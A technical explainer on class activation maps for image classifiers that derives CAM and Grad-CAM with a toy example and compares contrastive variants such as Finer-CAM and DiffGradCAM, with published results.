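# Class activation maps and the limits of gradient-based saliency explanations

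## How a class activation map is made

A class activation map (CAM) is a heatmap, usually laid over a photograph or a medical scan, that marks the regions which raised an image classifier's score for a particular class. Bright areas show strong support for the class, and dark areas show little or none. The name refers both to a method from 2015 and to the many methods developed from it. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers that each propose, refine or analyse such a map.

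People use the maps mostly to check whether a classifier gets its answers for an acceptable reason. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from a search engine. It was only 82% accurate on new pictures, and the heatmaps fell on faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added male nurses and female doctors and retrained the network, and the new model reached 90% accuracy on a more balanced test.

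The calculation behind a CAM is short, and most of it is the same in every method. The methods differ mainly in one set of numbers, the channel weights.

### From an image to a class score

The original method applies to convolutional neural networks. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, which are small grids of numbers. The layer slides each filter across its input, multiplies it with the patch underneath, and adds up the products. It then typically applies a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which sets negative results to zero. The grid of activations that one filter produces for an image is called its feature map, or channel. A high value in the map means that the filter's pattern is present at that position. Filters in early layers respond to things like edges, and filters in late layers respond to things like object parts.

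The grids also shrink as the image passes through the network. In *CAPE* (Chowdhury, Liao and colleagues, 2024), ImageNet pictures of 224 by 224 pixels produced maps of only 7 by 7 cells.

After the last convolutional layer, many networks apply global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its mean. *Network In Network* (2013) proposed this as a substitute for fully connected layers, the large blocks of weights that used to sit at the end of a network and tended to overfit. The resulting means, one per channel, form the embedding z. It contains no information about position, since shuffling the cells of a feature map would not change z.

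A linear classifier then turns z into class scores. For every class it holds one weight per channel, and the score is the weighted sum, plus a constant called the bias:

s = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + … + bias

Softmax converts the scores into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, so the results are positive and add up to 1.

In a toy example, a network processes a picture of a bird on a branch. Its last convolutional layer has three filters and a two-by-two grid. The first filter responds to the bird's body colour, the second to a mark on its wing, and the third to the branch.

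| Cell | A₁, body colour | A₂, wing mark | A₃, branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Top right | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Mean (the embedding z) | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The classifier has three classes and no bias term. Classes a and b are similar-looking species. The wing mark raises the score for a and lowers the score for b, while the score for c depends only on the branch.

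| Class | Weights | Score | Probability after softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3, 2, 0 | 3×2 + 2×1 + 0×2 = 8 | 95.0% |
| b | 3, −1, 0 | 3×2 − 1×1 + 0×2 = 5 | 4.7% |
| c | 0, 0, 1 | 0×2 + 0×1 + 1×2 = 2 | 0.2% |

The network predicts a. The decision boundary between two classes is the set of points where their scores are equal and the prediction changes. For a and c, the scores are equal where 3z₁ + 2z₂ = z₃. If the body colour and wing mark stayed the same, the branch average would have to rise from 2 to 8 before the prediction changed from a to c.

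The layers up to z describe the image in general terms, and only the final linear layer turns that description into class scores. Some models stop before that layer. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) defines a foundation model as any model trained on broad data, generally without human labels, that can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. One of its examples is CLIP, which connects images with text. A foundation model often outputs an embedding and no class scores, in which case there is no row of class weights to look up.

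### The original method: the classifier's own weights

Pooling discards position, so a heatmap has to go back to the feature maps as they were before pooling. Li, Zhao and colleagues, in *DiffCAM*, write the general recipe for the whole family as a weighted sum:

M = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ

The method multiplies each feature map by its channel weight, then adds the results cell by cell. The result, M, is a grid of the same size as the feature maps. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) point out in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* that each weight is global, meaning that the same number applies at every position in the feature map. Most later methods also use global weights, but a few do not.

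Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, took the weights straight from the linear classifier. To explain class a, they would use the weights that the classifier itself uses to score class a. The justification is one line of algebra. Write Z for the number of cells in the grid and leave out the bias. Then

s = Σₖ wₖ zₖ = Σₖ wₖ (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j) = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j) = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ M(i, j)

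The third step only swaps the order of the two sums, so the mean of the map is exactly the class score. Each cell of M, divided by Z, is that cell's share of the score. Zhou and colleagues write pooling as a sum, where most networks take an average, so in their version the total of the map equals the score. The pattern of the map is the same either way.

In the example, the map for class a is 3 times the body-colour map plus 2 times the wing-mark map. The top left cell is 3×4 = 12, the top right cell is 3×4 + 2×4 = 20, and both bottom cells are 0. The score is the mean, 32/4 = 8, and the top right cell accounts for 20/32, or about 63%, of it. Body colour contributes 12 of that cell's 20 points and the wing mark contributes 8, but the map shows only the sum over channels. A CAM therefore shows where the evidence is, but not which feature at that location mattered.

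Zhou and colleagues set the classifier's bias to zero, reasoning that it has little or no effect on classification performance. Pretrained classifiers usually keep their bias, in which case the mean of the map equals the class score minus the bias. Chowdhury and colleagues add the bias back to every cell because it contributes to the prediction. Spreading it evenly is about the only option, since it doesn't correspond to any location in the image.

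The method requires a network with convolutional layers followed by global average pooling and a single linear layer. Several popular networks in 2015 did not have this structure. Zhou and colleagues replaced the final layers of AlexNet, VGGnet and GoogLeNet, three standard image classifiers of the time, with an extra convolutional layer, pooling and one softmax layer. They then trained the altered networks further on the 1.3 million images of the ImageNet challenge. After these changes, the share of images whose top prediction was wrong rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGGnet and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet. Adding two more convolutional layers to AlexNet reduced its error to 44.9%.

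The maps made localisation possible, meaning overlap between a heatmap and the region a human has marked as relevant, without training the network on such markings. To get a box from a map, the researchers kept the cells above 20% of its maximum and drew a box around the largest connected patch. With some tuning of how many boxes to propose, the best network had a top-5 localisation error of 37.1% on the challenge's test set. Among networks trained with human-drawn boxes, AlexNet had an error of 34.2% and GoogLeNet 26.7%, so the gap to full supervision remained large within one architecture. Localisation also differs from faithfulness, which is how well a map reflects what the model's output depends on. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful heatmap should highlight the water, but the box test would count that map as a failure.

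Average pooling seems to localise objects slightly better than max pooling. Under average pooling, every responsive part of an object raises the score, whereas under max pooling only the strongest cell of each feature map counts. Zhou and colleagues therefore expected averaging to produce maps that cover more of the object. GoogLeNet's top-1 localisation error was 56.4% with average pooling and 57.8% with max pooling, at about the same classification accuracy.

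### Grad-CAM: weights from gradients

Retraining a network in order to explain it yields an explanation of the new network rather than the one somebody wanted to understand. Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) avoids this problem because it works on any convolutional network without modifying or retraining it, provided that one can compute derivatives through the layers after the chosen feature maps.

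The procedure starts with an ordinary forward pass, during which the user stores the feature maps of the last convolutional layer and the class score s, taken before softmax. A backward pass then yields the gradient of s with respect to every cell of every feature map. Each entry of this gradient is a rate of exchange: a value of 0.5 at some cell means that a tiny increase in the activation there would raise the score by half as much. Grad-CAM averages these entries over each feature map to get that map's channel weight, which Selvaraju and colleagues write as α:

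αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂s/∂Aₖ(i, j)

The map is again a weighted sum, this time with a ReLU around it:

M = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ)

Selvaraju and colleagues describe the weight as a partial linearisation of the layers after the feature maps. However complicated those layers are, the gradient replaces them with a linear approximation that holds near the given image. The approximation, and therefore the weights, can differ between images, whereas the weights of the original CAM are the same for every image.

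The method requires only the derivative of s, so s can also be the difference between two class scores, the probability of a caption, or the score of an answer to a question about a picture. Selvaraju and colleagues asked a question-answering model the colour of a fire hydrant in a picture. The map for the answer "red" covered the red lower part of the hydrant, and the map for "yellow" covered the yellow cap.

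The user also has to pick a layer, usually the last convolutional one, where the filters respond to whole parts of objects and the grid still has some spatial layout. Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from shallower layers located the object progressively worse.

The change of weights made little difference to how accurately the maps localised objects. On VGG-16, a 16-layer version of VGGnet, Grad-CAM had a top-1 localisation error of 56.5%, compared with 57.2% for the original CAM on the retrained variant. On the top-5 measure, CAM did slightly better, with an error of 45.1% against Grad-CAM's 46.4%. Grad-CAM's advantage is that it leaves the classifier unchanged. The unmodified network misclassified 30.4% of images, compared with 33.4% for the retrained one.

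Gradients are one way to get weights without retraining. Other methods mask parts of the image, or remove feature maps one at a time, and record how the score changes.

### Where the two methods coincide

For a large class of networks, CAM and Grad-CAM produce the same picture. The clearest proof is in Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, and it needs only the definitions given so far. Suppose that average pooling and one linear layer follow the feature maps. Then the score is

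s = Σₖ wₖ (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j) + bias

Each activation Aₖ(i, j) appears in this expression exactly once, multiplied by wₖ/Z. Its derivative is therefore

∂s/∂Aₖ(i, j) = wₖ/Z

The right-hand side does not depend on i or j, so the gradient is the same in every cell of a given feature map. Averaging over the Z cells leaves it unchanged, which gives αₖ = wₖ/Z. Grad-CAM's weighted sum is therefore the original CAM divided by Z. The bias drops out because the derivative of a constant is zero.

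For class a in the example, Z is 4, and the gradient is 3/4 everywhere in the body-colour map, 2/4 in the wing-mark map and 0 in the branch map. The Grad-CAM grid has 3 and 5 in the top row and zeros below, compared with 12 and 20 in the top row of the original. The Grad-CAM cells add up to 8, which is the average of the original cells. The two maps are identical after the same ReLU and the same rescaling to a fixed range.

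The constant 1/Z has caused some confusion. Selvaraju and colleagues state in their main text that α equals w, but they show in the appendix that the two agree only up to this factor. With pooling by sum, as in the formulas of Zhou and colleagues, the factor disappears and α equals w. The difference isn't noticeable in finished heatmaps, but someone who compares raw values from two software packages might notice it.

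The condition holds for many commonly used networks. Draelos and Carin name the ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet families, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues say that ending with a single linear layer has been the dominant approach since ResNet. If CAM and Grad-CAM produce different heatmaps on such a network, the person running them has probably made a mistake, most likely by using feature maps other than those the pooling layer averages, or by post-processing the two heatmaps differently. A paper that reports Grad-CAM results for the last layer of a ResNet has therefore, in effect, tested the original CAM.

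The proof fails if the network treats positions differently after the feature maps. VGG-16 does this because its first fully connected layer has a separate weight for every cell of every feature map. The gradient then varies from cell to cell, but Grad-CAM averages it into one number for each feature map. The resulting heatmap no longer adds up to the score, and Draelos and Carin found that it can highlight places the model did not use.

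### From the grid to the picture

M. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that users nearly always see an enlarged and normalised version of the grid. Chowdhury and colleagues give the common sequence as ReLU, enlargement, then rescaling to the range from 0 to 1. Each of these operations discards some information. Some software rescales before enlarging, which hardly changes the picture because the usual enlargement never produces values outside the grid's range.

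ReLU removes negative evidence. Suppose the branch counted against class a, with a weight of −1 instead of the example's 0. The score would fall from 8 to 6, and the map would hold 12 and 20 in the top row and −4 twice in the bottom row. ReLU would set the bottom row to zero, making the map identical to that of the original classifier, in which the branch had no effect on the score. The mean of the map would then be 8, although the score is 6.

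Selvaraju and colleagues justify ReLU on the ground that negative cells probably belong to other classes in the image. Without it, their top-1 localisation error rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. This is strong evidence that ReLU helps to outline the object, but weaker evidence that the discarded part was unimportant for the prediction, because the test compares maps with human-drawn boxes and doesn't measure any effect on the model's output. Another reason for caution is that the error fell slightly, from 59.65% to 58.19%, when they took the absolute value of every gradient entry, which counts evidence against a class as evidence for it. Selvaraju and colleagues also note that most ImageNet images contain only one class, so the test reveals little about confusion between classes.

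A second map can recover some of the negative evidence. Selvaraju and colleagues reverse the sign of the gradient before averaging, which highlights regions whose removal would make the model more confident in the class. For the altered class a, this map would show the branch. However, it shows negative evidence only where that evidence outweighs the positive evidence in the same cell. For class b in the original example, the wing mark counts against the class, but it is in the same cell as the body colour, and the cell's value is 12 − 4 = 8. Reversing the sign makes both top cells negative, ReLU sets them to zero, and the map is blank.

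Rescaling removes the absolute size of a map's values. The usual min-max method subtracts the smallest value in the map and divides by the range, so every map with any variation runs from 0 to 1. The table shows the three example maps before and after rescaling.

| Cell | a, raw | a, rescaled | b, raw | b, rescaled | c, raw | c, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 12 | 0.60 | 12 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
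| Top right | 20 | 1.00 | 8 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Mean | 8 | | 5 | | 2 | |

Class c has a probability of 0.2%, but its heatmap is just as bright as that of the winning class, so a bright heatmap doesn't mean the model was confident. Comparing rescaled maps can also mislead. In the raw maps, the top left cell is 12 for both a and b, but after rescaling it is 0.60 for a and 1.00 for b. Anyone who subtracts one rescaled map from the other will wrongly conclude that this part of the bird favours b. Chowdhury and colleagues show the problem on a photograph that involves two dog breeds, Siberian husky and Alaskan malamute, where the two maps have similar values and the difference between them has no useful meaning.

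Dividing all the maps by one shared maximum, here 20, is a partial fix that makes them comparable again. Chowdhury and colleagues accept this but correctly object that the values still do not add up to the model's probability. The raw map splits the class score into exact shares, but softmax does not preserve this split when it converts scores into probabilities. Applying softmax separately in each of the four cells and averaging the results gives class a 38%, while the network's actual output is 95%. Their own method, CAPE, fits a new output layer whose probability is by construction the sum of contributions from the cells. This requires an additional round of training, and the result again explains a somewhat different model.

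Enlarging a class activation map hides its lack of fine positional detail. When a 7 by 7 grid covers an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell gives a single value to a square of 32 by 32 pixels. Selvaraju and colleagues mention bicycles that their maps failed to highlight, and they suspect that a 14 by 14 grid is too coarse for anything so thin. Zhou and colleagues had similar concerns and removed layers from their networks to keep the final grid larger. Their GoogLeNet variant with a 14 by 14 grid had a top-1 localisation error of 56.4%, compared with 60.1% for the standard 7 by 7 version, although the standard version was the better classifier. The two networks differ in more than grid size, so resolution may not explain the whole gap.

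Enlarging the map also produces the smooth contours of a published heatmap. Bilinear interpolation, which Selvaraju and colleagues use, fills the space between two cell centres with a gradual transition. When the map for class a is enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels, the value on the right-hand side falls from 20 at the centre of the upper cell to 10 at the border and 0 at the centre of the lower cell. The upper part of the branch region therefore looks bright, even though the branch has a weight of zero for this class and the grid has a zero there. Printing the small grid next to the overlay, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues do, lets a reader see whether a bright patch comes from the grid or from the interpolation.

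## Choosing the score: one class or the difference between classes

Grad-CAM differentiates the score of a single class, but a classifier's prediction depends on how that score compares with the others. A feature that raises the scores of two similar species equally does not help the classifier choose between them. Grad-CAM also works on other quantities, so the user can choose one that reflects the comparison, such as the difference between the two scores. This choice often changes the heatmap more than switching from CAM to Grad-CAM does.

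### The direction across the boundary

In the bird example, classes a and b have equal scores where

w_a·z = w_b·z, or (w_a − w_b)·z = 0

Here w_a·z is the sum of the channel means, weighted by the weights of class a. The points that satisfy the equation form a flat surface in embedding space, the boundary between the two classes. Bias terms in the classifier would add a constant, which moves the boundary without turning it. The direction perpendicular to the boundary, its normal, is w_a − w_b, while the gradient of the score for a is w_a alone. In the example, the normal is (0, 3, 0) and the score gradient is (3, 2, 0), which are quite different directions.

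The shortest path from the bird's embedding (2, 1, 2) to the boundary with b reduces the wing mark from 1 to 0, a distance of 1. Moving against the gradient of the score for a instead reduces body colour and wing mark in the ratio 3 to 2, which removes evidence for both species. After a distance of about 1.66, the prediction changes to c, the branch class, without passing through b.

A map of the difference uses w_a − w_b as its channel weights:

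M = Σₖ (w_a,k − w_b,k) Aₖ

Only the wing mark has a nonzero weight, so the map holds 12 in the top right cell and 0 everywhere else. Its mean is 3, which equals the score difference 8 − 5. The subtraction cancels the body colour in the top right cell, so the map also shows the wing mark's evidence against b, which was not visible in the map for b alone.

The calculation also works at earlier layers, because the gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients. The boundary is usually curved at those layers, and the gradient of s_a − s_b at a given image is perpendicular to the surface of equal score difference through that image. It is normal to the boundary only if the image lies on the boundary. After the last pooling layer, the scores are linear in z, so the gradient has the same direction everywhere.

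### A shift that all classes share

A more basic problem with a single class score is that the classifier's output probabilities do not determine it. Suppose we add 5 to the weight that every class gives to the branch. All three scores rise by 5×2 = 10, from 8, 5 and 2 to 18, 15 and 12. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the probabilities remain 95.0%, 4.7% and 0.2%. On any other image, the three scores also change by the same amount, so the original and modified classifiers always give the same probabilities.

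Their maps for class a are different. The top row stays at 12 and 20, but both bottom cells rise from 0 to 20. After min-max rescaling, the branch is as bright as the wing mark, and the top left cell, which contains only the bird's body, is black. The a − b map does not change, because the 5 cancels in the subtraction.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, make this argument in general form for gradients with respect to the input pixels. Adding any function g of the image to all class scores changes every score gradient by the gradient of g but doesn't change the training loss or its gradient. They conclude that a score gradient is meaningless on its own. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, extend the point to hidden activations. They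 also prove that two training runs could in principle produce models with the same outputs and very different score gradients, but they don't show that this happens often.

Ordinary score maps tend to fall on recognisable objects, which would be surprising if the common part were arbitrary in practice. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because a class score can be read as an unnormalised log-density, a measure of how typical the image is of that class. If training happens to make this implied density resemble the real distribution of images, the score gradient will pick out the features that make a picture look like a member of the class. They tested the idea on an 18-layer ResNet and CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, by adding a training term that pulls the implied density towards the data. The closer the match, the more structured and explanatory the gradients became.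 The extra term also reduced accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2% in the main setting.

On this account, a map of one class's score can be informative and still not explain the decision. The features that make a picture look like a husky include fur and four legs, but a malamute has those too, so they don't explain why the model chose husky over malamute.

### Explaining the probability

An obvious alternative is to differentiate the probability, since it doesn't change under a common shift. The derivative of softmax gives

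∇p_a = p_a Σₖ pₖ (∇s_a − ∇sₖ), summed over all classes k other than a

Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, carries this over to the maps themselves. Before ReLU, the Grad-CAM map of the probability is

M(p_a) = p_a Σₖ pₖ (M_a − Mₖ)

The printed proof reverses a sign partway through, but the final formula is correct. The result holds for any layer and for any CAM method whose weights depend linearly on the gradient. A probability map is therefore a mixture of difference maps, each weighted in proportion to the rival class's probability. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) also concludes that back-propagating from the softmax output gives a weighted contrastive explanation, one that compares the class with its rivals.

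In the bird example, b gets about 95% of the probability that does not go to a, and c gets the other 5%. On the scale of the original CAM, the probability map has values of 0.03 and 0.58 in the top row and −0.01 in the bottom cells. After ReLU and rescaling, it looks almost the same as the a − b map.

The values are small because the pₖ of the rivals sum to 1 − p_a, so the whole mixture has the factor p_a(1 − p_a). This factor is 0.25 at a probability of 50%, 0.047 at 95% and 0.0099 at 99%, and it approaches zero as the model becomes certain. Cai shows a picture of an axolotl, a kind of salamander, that an 18-layer ResNet classified with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. The score map highlighted the animal, but the probability map did not. With unlimited precision, a uniformly small map would look normal after rescaling. But standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds 1 − 10⁻¹⁵ to 1, so rounding is the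 likely cause of the failure.

Taking the logarithm of the probability removes the factor p_a from the gradient but leaves 1 − p_a, so it helps with improbable classes but not with confident predictions. Lerma and Lucas tried it and saw hardly any change in Grad-CAM's maps, as expected, because taking the logarithm divides the whole map by a single number, which rescaling cancels.

Cai's own remedy is to differentiate the sum of the score and the log-probability, which adds the ordinary class map to the mixture:

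M = M_a + Σₖ pₖ (M_a − Mₖ)

On a picture of a tiger cat and a boxer dog, the score map for the cat also highlighted the dog, while the probability map and the combined map stayed on the cat. The combined map also highlighted the axolotl. But the added term makes the map depend on the common shift again, and that term dominates when the model is confident. For the bird, the combined map has 12.03 and 20.61 in its top row, close to the 12 and 20 of the plain class map. The combined map therefore avoids going blank for confident predictions by becoming less contrastive.

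There is little evidence on which option works better in practice. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that CAM methods tend to do better when they explain probabilities. Lerma and Lucas generally prefer probabilities, except for methods prone to vanishing gradients, among which they include Grad-CAM. They also found Grad-CAM software that differentiates the probability, although the original method uses the score. Anyone comparing maps from two packages should check this setting first.

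### Finer-CAM: subtracting the nearest classes

Contrasting classes predates the recent CAM variants. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018), a method called layer-wise relevance propagation produced almost the same map for "zebra" and "African elephant" on a picture of both animals, while a contrastive version marked only the zebra for "zebra". *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* (2022) describes an add-on to Grad-CAM that back-propagates a loss between the predicted class and a class the model did not predict.

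In *Finer-CAM*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025) apply the contrast to fine-grained classification, where classes are closely related species or car models. They compared the weight vectors of different classes and found that most pairs were dissimilar, but every class tended to have a few very close neighbours. For a photograph of a blue grosbeak, the Grad-CAM maps for the blue grosbeak and the grandala, another blue bird, were nearly identical because the blue body raises both scores. The two species differ mainly in the colour of their wings.

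Finer-CAM replaces the class score with s_c − γ s_d, where c is the class of interest, d is a similar class and γ is the comparison strength. The channel weights become

αₖ(c, d) = αₖ(c) − γ αₖ(d)

With γ = 0, the method is ordinary Grad-CAM. By default, γ is 0.6, and the method averages the weighted sums of feature maps for the three most similar classes before applying ReLU. It needs the scores for these classes but no images of them, unlike DiffCAM, which compares the input image with example images. The same subtraction can also use text prompts as classes.

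Zhang and colleagues found that subtracting one finished heatmap from another gives noisy pictures, because ReLU has already removed some of the information. Rescaling also causes the problem described earlier, where the bird's body appears to favour b.

The comparison strength also determines how much of a common shift survives. Rearranging the formula gives

s_c − γ s_d = (1 − γ) s_c + γ (s_c − s_d)

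At the default γ, the map is 40% class map and 60% difference map. In the bird example with b as the only rival, the top row holds 4.8 and 15.2, so the body colour is fainter but still visible. Adding 5 to every branch weight again raises both bottom cells from 0 to 8. A shift that all classes share is multiplied by 1 − γ, and averaging over three rivals doesn't change that factor. Only γ = 1 removes the shift completely, and larger values reverse its sign.

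Zhang and colleagues tested the method on five datasets of birds, cars, aircraft and fish. They trained a linear classifier on the output of CLIP's image encoder, which they kept fixed. The table shows the effect on Grad-CAM for CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species.

| Measure on CUB | Grad-CAM | With Finer-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation (higher is better) | 0.582 | 0.629 |
| Relative drop, top 5% of pixels masked (higher is better) | 0.101 | 0.112 |
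| Relative drop, top 10% of pixels masked (higher is better) | 0.113 | 0.121 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.024 | 0.024 |

Localisation here is the share of the heatmap inside a box around the whole bird, so the gain mainly suggests that the subtraction removes background. It is weak evidence about whether the map picks the right detail. For the deletion measure, the researchers masked pixels in order of brightness and recorded the area under the target class's probability curve. Finer-CAM did not change this area on CUB.

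Zhang and colleagues propose a new measure in the same paper, called the relative drop. It is the fall in the target's probability after masking, minus the fall in the probability of the most similar class. The improvement is small, about one percentage point on CUB, but consistent. Across three CAM methods, five datasets and two image encoders, the relative drop at 5% improved in 29 of the 30 comparisons.

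This measure rewards almost the same thing that the method computes. On Birds-525, another bird dataset, the relative drop rose from 0.174 to 0.198 when the researchers used only the second most probable class as the rival, a setting they describe as direct optimisation of the measure. The third class alone gave 0.178, the fourth gave 0.174, and the default average of three gave 0.192. The results show that Finer-CAM finds pixels that matter for a particular comparison, but they are weaker evidence that its maps are better explanations in general.

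The highlighted region depends considerably on the choice of rival. For an Andean siskin, a small yellow and black finch, it moved from the wing to the head to the back as the rival changed among the three most similar species. All three maps can be correct, since each concerns a different boundary. A published difference map should therefore state the rival and the value of γ. The relative drop peaked at γ = 0.8, but the researchers chose 0.6 after also considering the plain fall in the target's probability.

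Finer-CAM did not help in some cases where Grad-CAM had highlighted large areas outside the object. According to Zhang and colleagues, these cases often occurred when the classifier's prediction was wrong. The CLIP-based classifier was right on only 58.4% of CUB images. They also warn that the method may fall back to ordinary Grad-CAM when the classes with the closest scores do not look alike.

### DiffGradCAM: subtracting all the rivals

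A user who doesn't want to pick particular rivals can subtract a summary of all of them. Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, offer three summaries. With C classes in total, the quantity to differentiate is

- mean version: s_a minus the average score of the other C − 1 classes
- maximum version: s_a minus the highest score among the other classes
- log-sum-exp version: s_a − log( (1/(C − 1)) Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) ), summed over the other classes

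Log-sum-exp is a smooth approximation to the maximum. Its gradient is an average of the rival classes' gradients, weighted most heavily toward the highest-scoring class. The gradient of the maximum can jump when a slight change in the image changes which of two nearly tied rivals scores highest.

The table applies each choice to the bird example, on the scale of the original CAM and before ReLU. The last column shows the bottom cells after 5 is added to every class's branch weight. This addition doesn't change the top row.

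| Quantity differentiated | Channel weights | Top left | Top right | Each bottom cell | Each bottom cell, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of a | 3, 2, 0 | 12 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Finer-CAM, rival b, γ = 0.6 | 1.2, 2.6, 0 | 4.8 | 15.2 | 0 | 8 |
| Maximum version | 0, 3, 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean version | 1.5, 2.5, −0.5 | 6 | 16 | −2 | −2 |
| Log-sum-exp version | 0.14, 2.95, −0.05 | 0.57 | 12.38 | −0.19 | −0.19 |

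Apart from a constant, the log-sum-exp version equals log(p_a/(1 − p_a)), the log-odds of class a. Its map is the probability map divided by p_a(1 − p_a), so it contains the same mixture of rival classes without the factor that approaches zero at high confidence. Computing it directly from the scores should avoid both the axolotl problem and the common shift. In theory, this makes it a better fix than adding the class score back in, but it still needs a direct test on very confident predictions.

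Piland and colleagues compared the three versions with Grad-CAM on 5,000 ImageNet pictures and four pretrained networks. They rescaled all maps to between 0 and 1 and computed the mean squared difference. The mean version differed from Grad-CAM by less than 0.001 on every network. The maximum version differed by 0.085 to 0.094 on DenseNet, ResNet and Inception, which corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.3 per point of the map. The log-sum-exp version differed by 0.062 to 0.085 on the same three networks. Both were closer to Grad-CAM on ConvNeXt, a more recent design, where the maximum version differed by 0.031 and the log-sum-exp version by 0.006.

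The near-perfect match of the mean version follows from how softmax classifiers learn. Lerma and Lucas give the derivative of the usual training loss with respect to the score of class k as pₖ − tₖ, where tₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The gradient for that class's weights is therefore (pₖ − tₖ)z. The probabilities and the targets each sum to 1, so these gradients sum to zero over the classes, and a step of plain gradient descent changes the weights of individual classes but not their sum. Training normally starts from small random weights centred on zero, so the sum starts near zero. Weight decay, which is often added and shrinks all weights slightly at each step, pulls it closer still.

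Write w̄ for the average of the weight vectors over all classes, including a. The weights of the mean version are then

w_a − (average of the other classes) = (C/(C − 1)) (w_a − w̄)

If w̄ is close to zero, this is w_a multiplied by a constant, which is 1.001 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, so the two maps coincide after rescaling. The argument also covers earlier layers, because all classes share the part of the network before the final weights. It is exact only for optimisers that treat all weights alike. Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight, can let the sum drift. The bird classifier has hand-picked weights with an average of (2, 1/3, 1/3), so its mean version and its class map differ.

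This explains why ordinary Grad-CAM maps do not usually show a common shift, and why the mean version adds almost no contrast between similar classes on an ordinary ImageNet model. The average rival of a bird species blends hundreds of unrelated classes, such as boats and teapots, and nearly everything about the bird distinguishes it from that blend. Piland and colleagues favour resemblance to Grad-CAM because they want a replacement that behaves the same on normal models. The maximum and log-sum-exp versions do worse by that standard, but a reader who wants to know why the model chose one species over its closest rival needs the difference that counts against them here.

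The argument for the mean version is that it is more robust. A model can be trained to produce misleading heatmaps without changing its accuracy. Piland and colleagues measured how much each method's maps differed between a normal model and one trained this way, again using mean squared difference, where lower is better.

| Method | DenseNet | ResNet | Inception | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
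| Grad-CAM | 0.102 | 0.232 | 0.255 | 0.111 |
| Mean version | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.115 |
| Maximum version | 0.120 | 0.091 | 0.124 | 0.086 |
| Log-sum-exp version | 0.105 | 0.080 | 0.113 | 0.081 |

On three networks, the mean version's map moved much less than Grad-CAM's. On ConvNeXt it moved slightly more, and the maximum and log-sum-exp versions did better, but on DenseNet those two were no improvement over Grad-CAM. Inflating one class's score changes its gap to every other score, so Piland and colleagues are wrong to argue that the method is robust because such inflation leaves the gaps unchanged. The gaps stay the same only if all scores rise by the same amount. Subtraction therefore protects only against the part of a distortion that all classes share. A stable map is also not necessarily faithful to the model.

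The match on ordinary models suggests a quick check. If the class map and the mean version disagree clearly on a softmax classifier, the class scores contain a large common part, and the class map should not be trusted on its own. Agreement doesn't prove the opposite, as the ConvNeXt result indicates. The check requires one more backward pass. Piland and colleagues measured about 50 milliseconds for a DiffGradCAM map, roughly the same as for Grad-CAM.

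### Maps in units of probability

Difference maps are still in units of score, but some users want to know how many percentage points of a prediction come from each region. CAPE's new output layer computes this contribution for each cell. Chowdhury and colleagues apply softmax across the classes in each cell to get a local probability for each class. They multiply this probability by a weight for the cell, which they compute by averaging all the class maps and applying softmax across positions. The products are in percentage points, so the difference between two classes' maps is also in percentage points.

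Applied to the bird without further training, this gives the top left cell 10.4 percentage points for both a and b. The top right cell contributes 79.1 points to a and almost nothing to b, so the difference between the classes again comes only from the wing mark. The totals are 89.5% for a and 10.4% for b, compared with 95.0% and 4.7% in the original network. Chowdhury and colleagues reduce such gaps by training the new layer to imitate the old one. After this training, the method divides the husky's lead of 1.9 percentage points over the malamute among the grid cells of their photograph with the two dog breeds.

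The CAPE paper measures how much the maps of the two most probable classes overlap by keeping the cells above 20% of each map's maximum and dividing the shared area by the combined area. With a 50-layer ResNet, the overlap was 75.9% on CUB and 84.4% on ImageNet for the original CAM, and 13.4% and 11.0% for CAPE. The paper also reports 100% for Grad-CAM on both datasets. Grad-CAM and CAM are equivalent at the last layer of this network, so that figure probably reflects a software error or a different choice of layer.

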